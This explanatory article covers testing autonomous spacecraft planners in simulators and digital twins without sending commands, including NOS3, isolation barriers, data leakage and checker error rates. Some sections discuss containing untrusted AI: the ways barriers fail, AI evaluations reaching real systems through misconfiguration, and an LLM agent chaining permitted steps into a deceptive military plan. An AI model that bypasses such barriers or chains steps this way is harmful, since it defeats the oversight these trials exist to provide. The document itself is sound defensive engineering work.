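# Testing autonomous decision systems in a simulator or digital twin before any live command

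## What is a non-actuating trial?

A non-actuating trial is a test in which an autonomous system proposes commands for a spacecraft or other machine, but the commands cannot reach it. Engineers record the proposed commands and evaluate them, usually with a simulator that computes the effects they would have had. Names for such trials include shadow mode, silent testing and in-the-loop simulation. Engineers use these trials in driving and air traffic control as well as in spaceflight, to see how a system behaves before anyone decides whether to give it control.

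In this example, which uses invented figures, planning software on the ground proposes that a small Earth-observation satellite in low orbit make an extra imaging pass over a flooded valley, shortly before it enters the Earth's shadow. A mission simulator (software, sometimes with hardware attached, that computes how the vehicle, its environment and its ground links respond to commands) simulates the next orbit twice from the present state, once with the extra pass and once without. Each run is called a rollout. Without the pass, the battery holds 56 watt-hours at the start of the eclipse. Thirty-five minutes of darkness at a load of 18 watts use 10.5 watt-hours, so the charge falls to 45.5. The pass lowers the charge by another 6 watt-hours, partly because the camera draws power and partly because the satellite turns its solar panels away from the Sun. The minimum is then 39.5, below the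 operator's floor of 40. The simulator flags the violation and the engineers log it, but they send no command, and the satellite continues on its old schedule.

An error of one watt-hour in the battery model could have reversed that verdict. Even so, the calculation is routine. The University of York's *Using simulation*, a guide to testing autonomous satellites, lists time in eclipse among the standard outputs of mission analysis tools because it affects the power budget of any solar-powered satellite.

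### Proposal, authority decision, command, result

It is easy to talk about the extra pass as one event that either happened or didn't. Four separate things are involved.

The proposal is the command, or sequence of commands, that the system would send if it had authority, for example to point the camera at the valley at 14:10 and record for ten minutes. The authority decision is the recorded decision, by a person or a rule, to allow, change or refuse that proposal. The command is the message that a ground station then transmits. The executed result is what the satellite does when it receives the command, along with the physical effects. For example, the camera runs, the battery falls to a measured level, and the images show the valley or cloud.

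Each step from proposal to result can occur without the next. A flight controller can approve an imaging pass and then lose the ground station before sending the command. The satellite can receive the command and reject it, or run the camera as instructed while pointing two degrees off. A non-actuating trial produces proposals, and it also produces authority decisions if controllers review the proposals as they would real ones. It never sends a command to the vehicle, so it produces no real-world result. A log of 500 approvals from such a trial is therefore evidence about the software and the people who approved its output, but its only information about the satellite is what the simulator predicted.

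*Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) describes autonomy as authority that humans delegate to a system within limits. A system in a non-actuating trial can make decisions but has no authority to carry them out. People must decide whether to grant that authority, and the trial is meant to inform their decision.

### Which layer is on trial

Spacecraft control has several layers, and a proposal can come from any of them. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical stack, applied here to the imaging pass. A human operator at the top states an intent, in this case to get more pictures of the flood. A mission planner, human or software, decides which tasks would satisfy that intent and adds the pass to the schedule. A task execution layer turns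 the scheduled task into a request to the guidance layer, which issues waypoints, here a series of directions for the camera to face. Trajectory planning converts the waypoints into the attitude (orientation) that the satellite should hold at each moment. Low-level control converts the attitude into speeds for the reaction wheels, the flywheels at the bottom of the stack that turn the satellite when they speed up or slow down. Measurements travel back up so that each layer can correct its next output and the planner can tell the operator whether the job is feasible.

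The planner and the attitude controller need very different trials. The planner makes a few choices per orbit, and its typical mistakes include overcommitting the battery and scheduling the camera when the antenna needs to face a ground station. A simulator can test it with a coarse model that covers hours or weeks and treats pointing as perfect. The attitude controller acts many times during a single turn, and each output depends on how the satellite responded to the last one. Its mistakes include overshooting, oscillating and driving the wheels to their maximum speed. Testing it requires a model of the wheels, the sensors and the satellite's rotation that runs in small time steps.

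According to the University of York guide, mission-level satellite simulators cover periods from one orbit (about 90 minutes) to several months and usually omit sensors and actuators. Platform-level simulators include sensors and actuators and cover periods from part of an orbit to several orbits. Operational simulators are for rehearsing the work of the control room. They include the "flatsat", in which engineers lay the satellite's components out flat on a bench and operators command them as if they were in orbit.

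Success at one layer doesn't carry over to another. In 2026, Hobbs and colleagues tested a neural network that issued attitude waypoints, several layers above the wheels. During tests on the spacecraft's processor, they found that the network had to issue waypoints less often because the satellite needed time to settle between manoeuvres. A simulator in which every turn finished instantly would have hidden this problem.

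### Four arrangements

Trials can also be closed-loop, where the system's outputs change its later inputs, or open-loop, where they do not. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) gathered the views of people who test self-driving software. Its respondents mostly use open-loop tests for single components, for example to measure the accuracy of perception, and closed-loop tests for decisions.

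| Arrangement | Where the inputs come from | Do outputs affect later inputs? | Is a real outcome ever observed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded data | Logs from past operations or earlier simulations | No | With real logs, only the outcome of what the vehicle did at the time |
| Closed-loop simulation | The simulator | Yes | No |
| Shadow mode on live telemetry | The real vehicle, as it operates | No | Yes, but of the commands sent by whoever is in control |
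| Pre-uplink check | A finished plan and the latest data on the vehicle | No, the plan is already fixed | Yes, once the operators have sent the plan |

Replay is the cheapest of these. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing practice across several firms, found that driving companies replay logs from real roads and also reconstruct and extend them into new test scenarios. Replay is a fair test when the system's decisions don't affect what it observes next. The York guide describes a satellite that detects wildfires in its own images and sends alerts. Its decisions affect only how data is handled, so the next image arrives regardless. The project could therefore feed it real satellite pictures of Oregon, one frame every five seconds, and check both its accuracy and whether it kept up. Replay is less suitable for software that schedules imaging passes. If the software chooses a pass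 that the recorded satellite didn't take, the satellite's charge and view an hour later would differ from those in the recording. Hobbs and colleagues (2026) criticize conventional spacecraft testing for often relying on pre-recorded data for this kind of software, which checks that the code runs but not where its decisions lead.

Closed-loop simulation computes the consequences of each decision. In the battery case, a closed-loop trial would subtract the energy used in the pass from the simulated satellite's battery, give the planner the lower battery level and collect its next proposal. A planner that uses slightly too much energy on each orbit might look fine on any single orbit but run the battery down by the end of the day.

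Shadow mode means running the system on live data from a real vehicle while something else, human or software, keeps control. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical guide to systems that learn by trial and error, describes it as passive, with the new system logging what it would have done while the existing controller acts. Shadow mode is also established in air traffic control. Under a project described on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, control centres are to show that new data-sharing equipment can process live radar, flight plans and weather "without direct impact on air traffic". The project description treats live trials as a separate technique. For cars, a statistical proof of safety would need hundreds of millions of test kilometres, so *Bridging the Gap between Open Loop Tests and Statistical Validation* (2017) considers running the automated function in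 shadow mode in customers' cars, which already cover billions of kilometres a year.

In shadow mode, the sensors cannot show what would have followed from the software's decisions. If the software would have braked and the human driver did not, a second later the sensors report the road as seen from a car that kept going. Wang (2021), in *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation*, addresses this by running a virtual car in parallel with the real one. The virtual car receives the real sensor inputs, has no connection to the real actuators, and moves through a simulated world according to its own decisions. Once the two cars are in different places, the method transforms the coordinates of detected objects to fit the virtual car's position. It also limits how long each virtual car runs before a new one starts. This method is a hybrid of shadow mode and closed-loop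 simulation. *A Needle in a Haystack* (2021), a review of ways to find test scenarios for urban driving, argues that a reliable safety assessment needs the loop closed in some such way.

A pre-uplink check is the only one of the four arrangements in which the vehicle is meant to carry out the proposal afterwards. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) ran one in December 2025 for its Perseverance rover on Mars. A vision-language model, software that interprets images and text together, had planned two drives from orbital images and slope data. According to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), engineers processed the drive commands through a virtual replica of the rover and verified over 500,000 telemetry variables before sending anything. The rover then drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later, and JPL published the planned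 and actual routes of the second drive on one map. Everything up to the transmission was non-actuating, so the plan could be compared with an outcome only once the rover had driven.

Developers often run several kinds of trial in sequence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends evaluation on held-out scenarios, then stress tests in a simulator, replay on a digital twin, and shadow mode, all before a small live deployment with guardrails.

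### Digital models, shadows and twins

JPL uses "digital twin" for the replica of the rover, while Hobbs and colleagues (2026) use it for any detailed simulation that engineers have validated against spacecraft data. For trials of this kind, the term is useful in a narrower sense, meaning a model of one particular vehicle that its operators keep up to date with that vehicle's data. The difference matters in the battery case because a generic satellite model assumes a new battery, while a twin would model the worn one in orbit.

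Another, stricter classification is based on the direction in which data flows automatically. Kritzinger, Karner and colleagues (2018) used it in *Digital Twin in manufacturing* to sort the literature on factories, and Kling, Kaul and colleagues (2025) apply it to satellites in *A Digital Twin Architecture for Operating a Large Satellite Constellation*. With a digital model, people move the data by hand. With a digital shadow, data flows automatically only from the real object to its digital counterpart. With a full digital twin, data flows automatically both ways. A full twin of a satellite would analyse incoming telemetry, judge how serious an anomaly is, and choose and send commands to address it. Kritzinger and colleagues found few publications about full twins, and most work described as twinning concerned models or shadows.

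By this classification, a full twin is a control system, and connecting one to a satellite, even just to test it, would give it the means to act. A non-actuating trial can cut the return path, leaving a digital shadow that receives telemetry and writes its proposals to a log, though verifying the cut is a separate problem. Alternatively, it can keep the return path and connect it to something harmless, such as a simulator. Kling and colleagues plan to test their twin in this second way before using it in operations. They have extended a NASA simulator of a single small satellite to simulate a whole constellation, which would exchange telemetry and commands with the twin. At the time of their paper, connecting the twin was still ongoing research.

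### Real hardware on the bench

A trial can include flight hardware and remain non-actuating. In a processor-in-the-loop test, the autonomous software runs on the flight processor, which exchanges observations and commands with a simulator in a closed loop. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, real sensors, actuators or control boards join the processor in that loop. In the version Hobbs and colleagues built in 2026, the processor commanded a real attitude control board, which drove real reaction wheels, and a nearby computer calculated how the satellite would have turned. The trial was still non-actuating because the wheels were on a bench and the satellite received no commands.

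*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) compares test environments by the claims they can support. A simulator allows repeatable, low-risk closed-loop exploration, but without calibration against reality it can't establish that the real machine would behave the same way. A hardware-in-the-loop rig gives evidence about real code, devices and timing, but can't by itself establish how the machine would behave in the field.

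### The trust gap

Even if flight is the better test, few operators will risk a spacecraft purely to try out a prototype. Hobbs and colleagues (2026) call the obstacle a "trust gap". Autonomous systems have had too little testing for operators to trust them, so operators don't allow them much testing. Hobbs and colleagues (2022) explain why this problem is especially hard to solve in space. Nobody can fully reproduce the radiation, gravity and dust of space on the ground, so some of the evidence can only come from flight. But flight is expensive, and a mistake can cause a collision, creating debris that can cause further collisions.

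An autonomous system needs testing to earn trust, but testing it on a live satellite already requires trust. A non-actuating trial eases this problem because engineers can run it with almost no trust in the system. A bad proposal takes up some of their time but does not affect the satellite. The system can make thousands of decisions, including decisions in emergencies that no operator would stage on purpose, and its developers can fix what goes wrong before it commands a real satellite. The trial solves only part of the problem, however. Its evidence is only as good as the simulator or recorded data behind it, and falls well short of flight qualification, the formal demonstration that a design meets its requirements with margin in the conditions of its mission.

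More trust is not always the right outcome of a trial. The 2022 paper treats trust as something to calibrate, because people who trust automation too much rely on it where it is unsuited, while people who trust it too little leave a reliable system switched off. A trial that shows a planner overdrawing the battery on one orbit in fifty is successful, even if the planner never flies.

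## How can a system propose commands without sending them?

Engineers usually route the commands somewhere other than the real system. In the flood example, the planner writes its proposal, a program translates it into commands, and a simulated satellite carries them out and returns telemetry. This arrangement can fail if a command reaches the real satellite, or if the planner has better data or more time than it would have in service.

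NOS3, the NASA Operational Simulator for Space Systems, is an open-source simulator. Its developers made it for STF-1, a satellite about the size of a loaf of bread, so that they could work on the flight software with a completely virtual spacecraft. Brown, Cutright and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automation of Mission Operations & Testing with Digital Twins* that a team adding machine learning to a spacecraft needs a working stand-in for the spacecraft and its data traffic before it can begin testing. Depending on the design, that can mean simulating everything from the power system to the ground control software. NOS3 supports the development of OnAIR, a plugin that adds machine learning to flight software.

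### One cycle, from snapshot to log

The cycle starts with a snapshot of the satellite's state, including its orbit, attitude, battery charge and stored schedule, and the time each value was measured. Suppose the planner makes its decision at 13:20, but the satellite's last contact with a ground station ended at 12:48 and the newest battery reading is from 12:46. The battery has been charging or discharging for 34 minutes since that reading, so the engineers start the simulator at 12:46 and run it forward to 13:20 under the schedule the satellite was following.

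Earlier simulators often needed a specialist to configure each run, but some operators have automated this step. *Digital Twin for Satellite Operations* (Scott, Belcheva and colleagues, 2025) describes a twin at the satellite company EnduroSat that calculates the satellite's current state from telemetry, starts simulations from that state and can run several scenarios in parallel.

NOS3 takes its starting conditions from configuration files. According to NOS3's developer guide, *Simulators*, one setting holds the start time, in seconds from a reference date in 2000. Other files describe the simulated components and the satellite's motion. To start from a snapshot, engineers would have to write its values into these files and restore the state of the flight software. If the real satellite is in a power-saving mode and the simulated one has just booted, the same command can affect them differently.

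The planner then receives only the telemetry, orbit predictions and contact schedule that it would have at 13:20 in service. It proposes to image the valley from 14:10 to 14:20. The engineers save this proposal before any other program alters it.

Next, a translator converts the proposal into the mission's real command format. Many missions use packets that follow the standards of the CCSDS, an international committee of space agencies. According to NOS3's *Ground Systems*, the simulator uses these packets for all its commands and telemetry. A primary header identifies the application that should receive the packet, and a secondary header identifies the specific command. The imaging pass might become four packets: turn to the valley, start recording, stop recording, turn back.

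Translating a proposal into commands can expose errors that a scheduling model would miss. Suppose the planner proposes a ten-minute (600-second) recording, but the camera's recording command stores the duration in a single byte, which limits it to 255 seconds. Rejecting the proposal exposes a gap in the planner's model of the camera, whereas silently cutting the recording to 255 seconds tests a shorter pass than the planner proposed and makes the battery result look better than it should. If the planner produces ordinary language, the translator also has to reject text that corresponds to no command. *LLMSat* (Maranto, 2024) tested a planner of this kind, a large language model acting as the high-level controller of a spacecraft in the spaceflight game Kerbal Space Program.

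The ground software sends the finished packets to the simulated satellite through one of two NOS3 interfaces, debug or radio. NOS3's *Scenario* on COSMOS, one of its ground software packages, compares the debug interface to plugging a cable straight into the spacecraft, while the radio interface behaves like the link that a real operator uses. A trial of a ground planner should use the radio interface. Telemetry on the radio interface is off at first, so the engineers must send a command to enable it before the planner can receive any.

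Finally, the engineers store everything they need to run the cycle again: the inputs, the original proposal, the translated packets, the resulting telemetry, the configuration files, and the version of every program involved. They also keep the random seeds, which are the starting values for the random number generators in the planner and the simulator. COSMOS already captures all commands from the ground. Singh and colleagues recommend also storing hashes, short fingerprints that change if a file changes, because simulator defaults and online services can change between runs. Without these records, an engineer who later gets a different result can't tell whether the planner or its surroundings changed. Linking a decision to what a real satellite later did requires a fuller record.

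### What is real in NOS3

| Part | What NOS3 uses | Real or modelled? |
|---|---|---|
| Ground software | YAMCS by default, or another mission control package | Real |
| Command format | CCSDS packets | Real |
| Radio link | A radio simulator that passes network messages | Modelled |
| Flight software | NASA's core Flight System, a reusable framework for spacecraft software | Real, except for the applications that receive commands and send telemetry |
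| Flight processor | An ordinary computer | Absent |
| Data buses between components | A message-passing program, NOS Engine | Modelled, down to individual bytes |
| Sensors, actuators and power system | One simulator for each component | Modelled |
| Orbit, rotation, sunlight and magnetic field | A dynamics simulator named 42 | Modelled |

The flight software can be real because NOS3 replaces only the layer beneath it. According to NOS3's *Architecture*, the simulated components connect through a hardware library. An application reads a magnetometer through the same function call whether the magnetometer is physical or simulated. Each component simulator takes exact values from 42 and turns them into the messages that the hardware would produce. For example, a GPS simulator writes the satellite's position in a GPS receiver's format.

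The two exceptions in the flight software are the applications that receive commands and send telemetry. In NOS3 they use ordinary network messages, and NOS3's developers state that these applications "are not meant for flight operations". A successful trial therefore tests the flight code that acts on a command, but not the code that would receive the command from a real radio.

EnduroSat's digital twin models the on-board computer, including its responses to faults, and maps operational commands onto that model. The engineers leave full testing of the flight software to a separate tool so that the twin stays fast. This is suitable for checking a plan, but a plan that works in the twin could still fail because of a bug in the real flight software.

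*A Digital Twin Approach for Spacecraft On-Board Software Development and Testing* (Colagrossi, Silvestrini and colleagues, 2026) describes a rig at the Politecnico di Milano that includes a physical on-board computer, which NOS3 lacks. Small programmable circuits imitate the sensors and actuators around the computer, reproducing their electrical signals and timing as well as their data. Engineers can replace one of these circuits with the real device, turning a processor-in-the-loop test into a hardware-in-the-loop test.

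### Barriers between the planner and the satellite

The weakest barrier is an instruction, in the system's prompt or settings, to propose commands and never send them. It works only if the system follows it, and the engineers don't yet trust the system's behaviour.

A software switch is better because it is outside the system under test. With a "dry run" setting, for instance, the program that normally transmits commands writes them to a file instead. But a switch protects only the path it is on. NOS3's debug and radio channels use different network ports, so a switch on the radio channel doesn't stop commands sent through the debug channel. A software update can also reset the switch to its default, or an engineer can turn it off for another job and forget to turn it back on.

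Withholding the keys from the system is an even stronger safeguard, because the vehicle itself then rejects any command the system sends. NASA's *CryptoLib* is a software library that implements the CCSDS security protocol for messages between a ground station and flight software. With authentication, the flight software uses a secret key to check where a command came from, and discards it if the check fails. Encryption alone serves a different purpose, which is to keep outsiders from reading the message.

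This barrier has two conditions, and NOS3's *Scenario* on command encryption illustrates both. First, the vehicle must reject unauthenticated commands. The exercise begins in clear mode, in which the simulated satellite accepts commands with no protection. Second, the planner must have no access to any program that holds the keys. In the exercise, the user sends the same command from COSMOS each time and selects clear, encrypted or authenticated mode in a separate CryptoLib window. COSMOS doesn't need the keys because CryptoLib applies the protection afterwards. On a ground system with this layout, a planner without keys could still get its commands authenticated by passing them to COSMOS.

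The strongest barrier is having no network route from the planner to the transmitter. NOS3 provides some separation by running each process in a container, an isolated environment within a computer, and putting groups of containers on separate virtual networks. But the containers can still share one physical computer, and if that computer also connects to the operations network, the separation depends on the computer's settings. A separate machine with no connection to the operations network is safer.

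A planner in shadow mode needs live telemetry, so it must have some connection to the live system. A data diode, which is hardware that physically carries data in only one direction, can let telemetry in without letting commands out. Software that shadows the controller on board the satellite is harder to isolate. If it runs on the flight computer, it shares a machine with the programs that move the wheels, and engineers may have to rely on a software switch or restricted permissions instead.

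Several barriers are better than one only if they can fail separately. Singh and colleagues give the example of a software stop command that waits in the same blocked message queue as the commands it is supposed to stop. They are especially concerned about the move from software to bench hardware, when a message that once only changed a number in a simulator can reach a powered actuator. For that stage, they want interlocks and emergency stops that work independently of the controller, and a test that recovery after a stop doesn't silently restore the controller's authority.

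### Testing the barriers

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, released by the AI company Anthropic on 30 July 2026, reports that AI evaluations reached real outside systems because of misconfiguration, so engineers have to test isolation instead of assuming it. Singh and colleagues likewise give their highest containment grade only to trials with a tested boundary and a way to intervene.

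A suitable test command is the no-op, short for "no operation". Flight software acknowledges it and adds one to a command counter, but does nothing else. The engineers first send it to the simulated satellite to confirm that the command is valid. The simulated counter should rise by one, and in COSMOS the count of bytes on the radio line should rise too. Without this check, a barrier that blocks nothing could appear to work because the command was badly formed and no satellite would accept it.

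They then try to send the same no-op to the real satellite from the planner's machine and user account. The flight controllers have to agree to this beforehand. The attempt should take place during a contact, when the ground station can transmit, because otherwise the counter would stay unchanged even if nothing blocked the command.

The engineers can check what happened in the transmitter's log, which lists what left the antenna, and in the satellite's telemetry, which includes counts of the commands it accepted and rejected. The controllers may be sending routine commands during the same contact, so the engineers need to compare the counts with what they expect. If the accepted count was 112 before the contact and the controllers sent nine valid commands, it should now be 121. A count of 122 means the satellite accepted an extra command. The rejected count should not have changed. If it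 rose by one, the no-op probably reached the satellite, where only the last barrier stopped it.

The log and the counts may also not match. If the log contains the no-op but neither count changed, the route is open and the satellite missed the message. If the accepted count is too high but the log contains only the controllers' nine commands, there may be a second transmitter or a path missing from the test.

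A blocked no-op tests only the first barrier it meets. If the software switch stops it, the engineers learn nothing about the keys. They can test the keys on the simulator by turning the switch off, setting the simulated satellite to require authentication, and sending the no-op in clear mode. On the real satellite, they would have to deliberately transmit the no-op to run that test. They need to repeat the whole procedure after any change to the network, the user accounts or the ground software, since any such change could open a new path.

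### Data from the future

Even a perfectly isolated trial can give a false result if the planner receives data that would not have arrived yet in service. Suppose a satellite records a dip in battery voltage at 13:05 but can't report it until its next contact, at 14:02. In an archive sorted by time of measurement, the dip comes before the planner's decision at 13:20. If engineers replay "everything up to 13:20", the planner receives the reading and declines the imaging pass. In service, it would have made that decision without the reading.

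To prevent this, engineers need to know both when the satellite measured each piece of data and when it reached the planner, and they should select data by arrival time. The same applies to data that people improved later. If analysts refined an orbit estimate for 13:20 the next morning, the refined version was not available at 13:20.

Timestamps on a display can add to the confusion. COSMOS stamps each telemetry packet with its own time, but NOS3's developers recommend using spacecraft time for analysis. Spacecraft time is right for working out what happened on the satellite, but it doesn't show when the data reached the ground, so a trial has to record arrival times separately.

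Closed-loop simulation can leak information too, because the simulator holds the satellite's exact state. NOS3's code repository includes a module, truth_42_sim, that forwards the true motion data from 42 to the COSMOS telemetry displays, which helps engineers see what is actually happening in the simulation. A planner with access to the same data would get the satellite's exact attitude, while a real satellite can only estimate it from imperfect sensors. The planner should read only telemetry that arrives over the simulated radio.

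Engineers can look for leaks by rerunning a decision after scrambling all the data the planner shouldn't have, both data that arrived later and the simulator's exact values. If the seeds and legitimate inputs stay the same, the proposal should too. If it changes, the planner is probably using some of the scrambled data. Engineers should repeat the check on many decisions, because leaked data may not affect every proposal.

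### The stopped clock

A planner takes time to compute its answer, and the satellite keeps moving while it does. A simulator can easily lose this time. NOS3 distributes time to its components as numbered ticks, and each component converts the count into a simulated time:

simulated time = start time + (number of ticks × simulated microseconds per tick) / 1,000,000

The time driver is the program that issues the ticks, and a separate setting controls how many real microseconds it waits between them. If both settings are 10,000, the simulation runs in roughly real time. Lowering the real wait to 1,000 lets it run up to ten times as fast.

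The simplest way to connect a slow planner is to pause the simulator's clock until the planner finishes. Ninety seconds of computing then take no simulated time, although a satellite in low orbit would have travelled about 675 kilometres. This is harmless for the decision at 13:20, because the proposal can't be sent up before 14:02 anyway. But suppose a new flood alert arrives at 14:07 and the contact ends at 14:08. In service, the planner would finish at 14:08:30, after the contact had ended. With the clock paused, it finishes at 14:07, in time for the contact, and the trial records a success that could not have happened in service.

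Running the simulator fast causes the opposite error. At ten times normal speed, 90 seconds of computing takes up 15 simulated minutes, and the planner misses contacts it would have made in service.

Delays do more damage in lower layers of control. Singh and colleagues note that a correct action can destabilize a control loop if it arrives after its deadline. They distinguish hard deadlines, which the system must always meet, from firm deadlines, after which the result is useless, and soft deadlines, after which it gradually loses value. An average computing time can hide missed deadlines. An attitude controller that takes 40 milliseconds on average may still miss a 100-millisecond deadline once in a thousand cycles. The log therefore needs to record the full spread of computing times and the number of missed deadlines.

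Engineers can pause the simulator while the planner works, as long as they then run it forward by the planner's computing time before delivering the proposal. They should add any time for human review and any wait for a ground station. They also need to measure the computing time on the kind of computer the planner would use in service, since a large server may finish in two seconds a job that takes a flight processor several minutes.

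The simulator in the Milan rig sets the time for the whole test. It advances in fixed steps, up to 20,000 a second, and the circuits that imitate the sensors and actuators keep pace with it. The simulator does not pause for the flight software, so if the software takes too long, its output arrives late, as it would in orbit. Colagrossi and colleagues can also delay or corrupt the data from a simulated sensor without changing the shared clock, to test how the software handles a late reading.

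## How is a proposal judged in the simulator?

Engineers put each proposal through several checks, usually starting with the fastest. A program can reject a malformed command in a millisecond, while simulating the next few hours may take minutes, so it makes sense to simulate only the proposals that have passed all the other checks.

The format check confirms that each command exists and that its values are in range. In the flood example, this check catches the 600-second recording, which is longer than the camera's command accepts. The permission check compares the commands with a list of what the planner may do. The planner might be allowed to point the camera, for example, but not to fire the thrusters or lower the battery floor. The next check compares the commands with the satellite's present state, because a valid, permitted command can still be wrong at 14:10 if the memory is full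 or the satellite has dropped into a power-saving mode.

To forecast a proposal's effects, engineers run the simulator forward from the present state under the proposal and check for broken limits at every point along the way. If they checked only the final state, they would miss a battery that drops below its minimum charge during an eclipse and has recharged an hour later.

The rollout has to last long enough for any harm to show. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026), which tests language-model agents on a simulated chemical plant, uses 30 minutes. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) simulates aircraft for up to an hour. For the imaging pass, 90 minutes would cover the eclipse and the recharge after it, but a slow drain over many orbits could take a day of simulated time to show. In one of the chemical plant cases, an agent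 kept adjusting a reactor whose gas vent was failing. Its changes upset the balance of the whole process, a drum elsewhere ran low, and the plant stopped almost four hours into the run. A 30-minute forecast made at the start could not have reached that point. But a checker with 30-minute rollouts found an action that kept this plant running, so a short horizon is sometimes enough.

### Compared with what?

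The simulator needs to run one rollout with the proposal and another in which the system does nothing new, so that engineers can see what difference the proposal makes. A rollout of the proposal alone can mislead them. For example, if the battery is so low that it will fall below its lower limit in the next eclipse whatever the planner does, every proposal will break that limit, including a helpful one that switches off a heater.

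Doing nothing is sometimes the better choice. In another of Vyas and Mercangöz's cases, a drum that feeds liquid to a distillation column was leaking, and an agent lowered the drum's target level. This drew more liquid from the drum, and the plant stopped about 23 minutes into the run. Without an agent, it would have run for about 46 minutes.

Engineers can also compare a proposal with a reference plan, such as the schedule human planners had already made. This is a harder test than comparing it with taking no action, and it shows whether the proposal is good by ordinary standards. Mallard, the air traffic agent that Kent and colleagues describe, starts with the route that would be most efficient for each aircraft if there were no conflicts, then changes only the parts that cause conflicts.

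Comparing a proposal with a reference plan is a poor test when many different plans would be acceptable. *AeroEval* (Astu, Rabha and Simmhan, 2026) tests drone programs written by language models. For simple navigation tasks, it compares the simulated flight with a reference path. The drone must pass through the same number of waypoints, each within two metres of the reference, so a drone that completed the task by a different route would fail. For surveys and inspections, which have many valid routes, *AeroEval* instead checks properties of the flight, such as whether the drone covered the whole field and avoided the buildings.

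### Two watt-hours to spare

The size of the safety margin can determine whether a proposal passes. In this example, again with invented figures, a satellite has a 100 watt-hour battery charged to 80%, and its operator has set a floor of 60%. The ordinary load during the eclipse uses 12 watt-hours and the imaging pass uses another 6, which leaves 62%, so the proposal passes.

Now suppose the real load is 10% higher than the simulator assumes. The satellite uses 19.8 watt-hours instead of 18, leaving 60.2% charge. The pass is still acceptable, but the charge would fall below the floor if the load were more than about 11% above the modelled value.

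| Condition | Lowest charge without the pass | Lowest charge with the pass | Is the pass above the 60% floor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As modelled | 68% | 62% | Yes |
| Load 10% higher | 66.8% | 60.2% | Yes, barely |
| Load 12% higher | 66.6% | 59.8% | No |
| Battery worn to 90 watt-hours | 66.7% | 60% | Exactly on it |
| Worn battery and load 10% higher | 65.3% | 58% | No |

Operators with the same satellite, proposal and simulator can reach different decisions, depending on the margin they require. An operator who requires the charge to stay above 60% in the expected case would accept the pass, as would one who requires it to stay above 60% with a load 10% higher. An operator who wants three percentage points to spare would refuse it. A sensible margin depends on how wrong the simulator tends to be, which engineers have to measure separately.

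Margins can also be relative to doing nothing. Vyas and Mercangöz use a rule of this kind in one of their checkers. They scale each quantity so that it equals 1 at its normal value and 0 at its limit. For a lower limit such as the battery floor, the formula is:

margin = (lowest value in the rollout − limit) / (normal value − limit)

The checker rejects a proposal if the rollout crosses a limit, or if its smallest margin is more than 0.2 below the smallest margin with no action. In this example, the battery's floor is 60%, and its charge falls to 68% without the pass and 62% with it. If the engineers define the normal charge as 80%, the smallest margin is (68 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.4 without the pass and 0.1 with it. The pass lowers the margin by 0.3, so the checker rejects it even though the battery stays above the floor. If they define the normal charge as 100%, the margins are 0.2 and 0.05.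 The pass then lowers the margin by only 0.15, so the checker accepts it.

### False acceptance and false rejection

A checker's false-acceptance rate is the share of bad proposals that it passes, and its false-rejection rate is the share of good proposals that it refuses. To measure either, engineers need an independent way to decide which proposals were good, such as a panel of experts or a more detailed simulation.

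The acceptance rate is much easier to measure, but it mixes the two errors. Suppose a planner makes 100 proposals, of which 60 are good. One checker accepts 57 good proposals and 3 bad ones. Another accepts 30 good and 30 bad. Both have an acceptance rate of 60%, but the second does worse than accepting 60% of proposals at random. The acceptance rate also changes with the planner. A planner that proposed only trivial actions would have nearly all of them accepted, whatever the quality of the checker.

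In Astu and colleagues' system, a language model writes a drone program from a request in ordinary language. The system first checks that the code parses and that the functions it calls exist, and a language model judges whether the program matches the request. If the program passes, it flies a simulated drone, and a language model compares the recorded flight with the mission's requirements. After a failure, the model that wrote the program receives a diagnosis and tries again.

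The generator produced 293 programs for five kinds of mission, including deliveries, farm surveys and tower inspections. Of these, 151 passed the checks on the program, but 103 of those failed in simulated flight. The remaining 48 passed everything (the paper also gives a count of 44).

The two sets of checks caught different mistakes. With only the program checks, delivery drones flew straight into a building in 8 of 10 runs, and farm surveys started from the wrong edge of the field in all 10. With only the flight check, programs for searching and tracking called functions incorrectly in 4 of 10 runs. Astu and colleagues allowed up to three new attempts per run and measured success rates of 44% with the program checks alone, 56% with the flight check alone and 88% with both.

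When allowed more attempts, the full system succeeded in 44 of 50 runs, compared with 17 of 50 for a generator that had one try and no checks. On 20 simpler navigation tasks, adding the checks to a generator that already learned from simulator feedback raised successes from 11 to 19. However, a run counted as successful if the system's own checks accepted a program, so some of the 44 accepted programs may be bad.

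To find out how often that happens, Astu and colleagues compared the flight checker's verdicts with those of experts on 15 simulated flights. The checker accepted all three flights that the experts accepted, but also 3 of the 12 they rejected, a false-acceptance rate of 25%. It gave the same answer on all three repetitions for 14 of the 15 flights, including at least two of the three it wrongly accepted. It judged obstacles and coverage from a list of coordinates and a written description of the surroundings, without any program to calculate the geometry, although a short program could measure the distance from a flight path to a wall exactly.

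Fifteen flights are too few to estimate the false-acceptance rate precisely, but a rough calculation shows how much it matters. Suppose the later stages accepted one in four bad programs and rejected no good ones. The 103 rejections would then imply about 137 bad programs in total, of which about 34 were accepted, leaving only about 14 sound programs among the 48 accepted. If the false-acceptance rate were 5%, only about five of the 48 would be bad, even though the overall acceptance rate would be the same.

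Three accepted programs also flew a small real drone in an open field, under supervision, and all three flights succeeded.

### Steps that are harmful only together

Checking commands one at a time can miss a harmful plan if each step is permissible by itself. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, give an example from military medical evacuation. An agent requests a protective medical marking for an aircraft and plans a route across the front line. It then amends the free text of the cargo list to mention ammunition, and orders the crossing. Together, these steps put a protected medical marking on an aircraft carrying ammunition.

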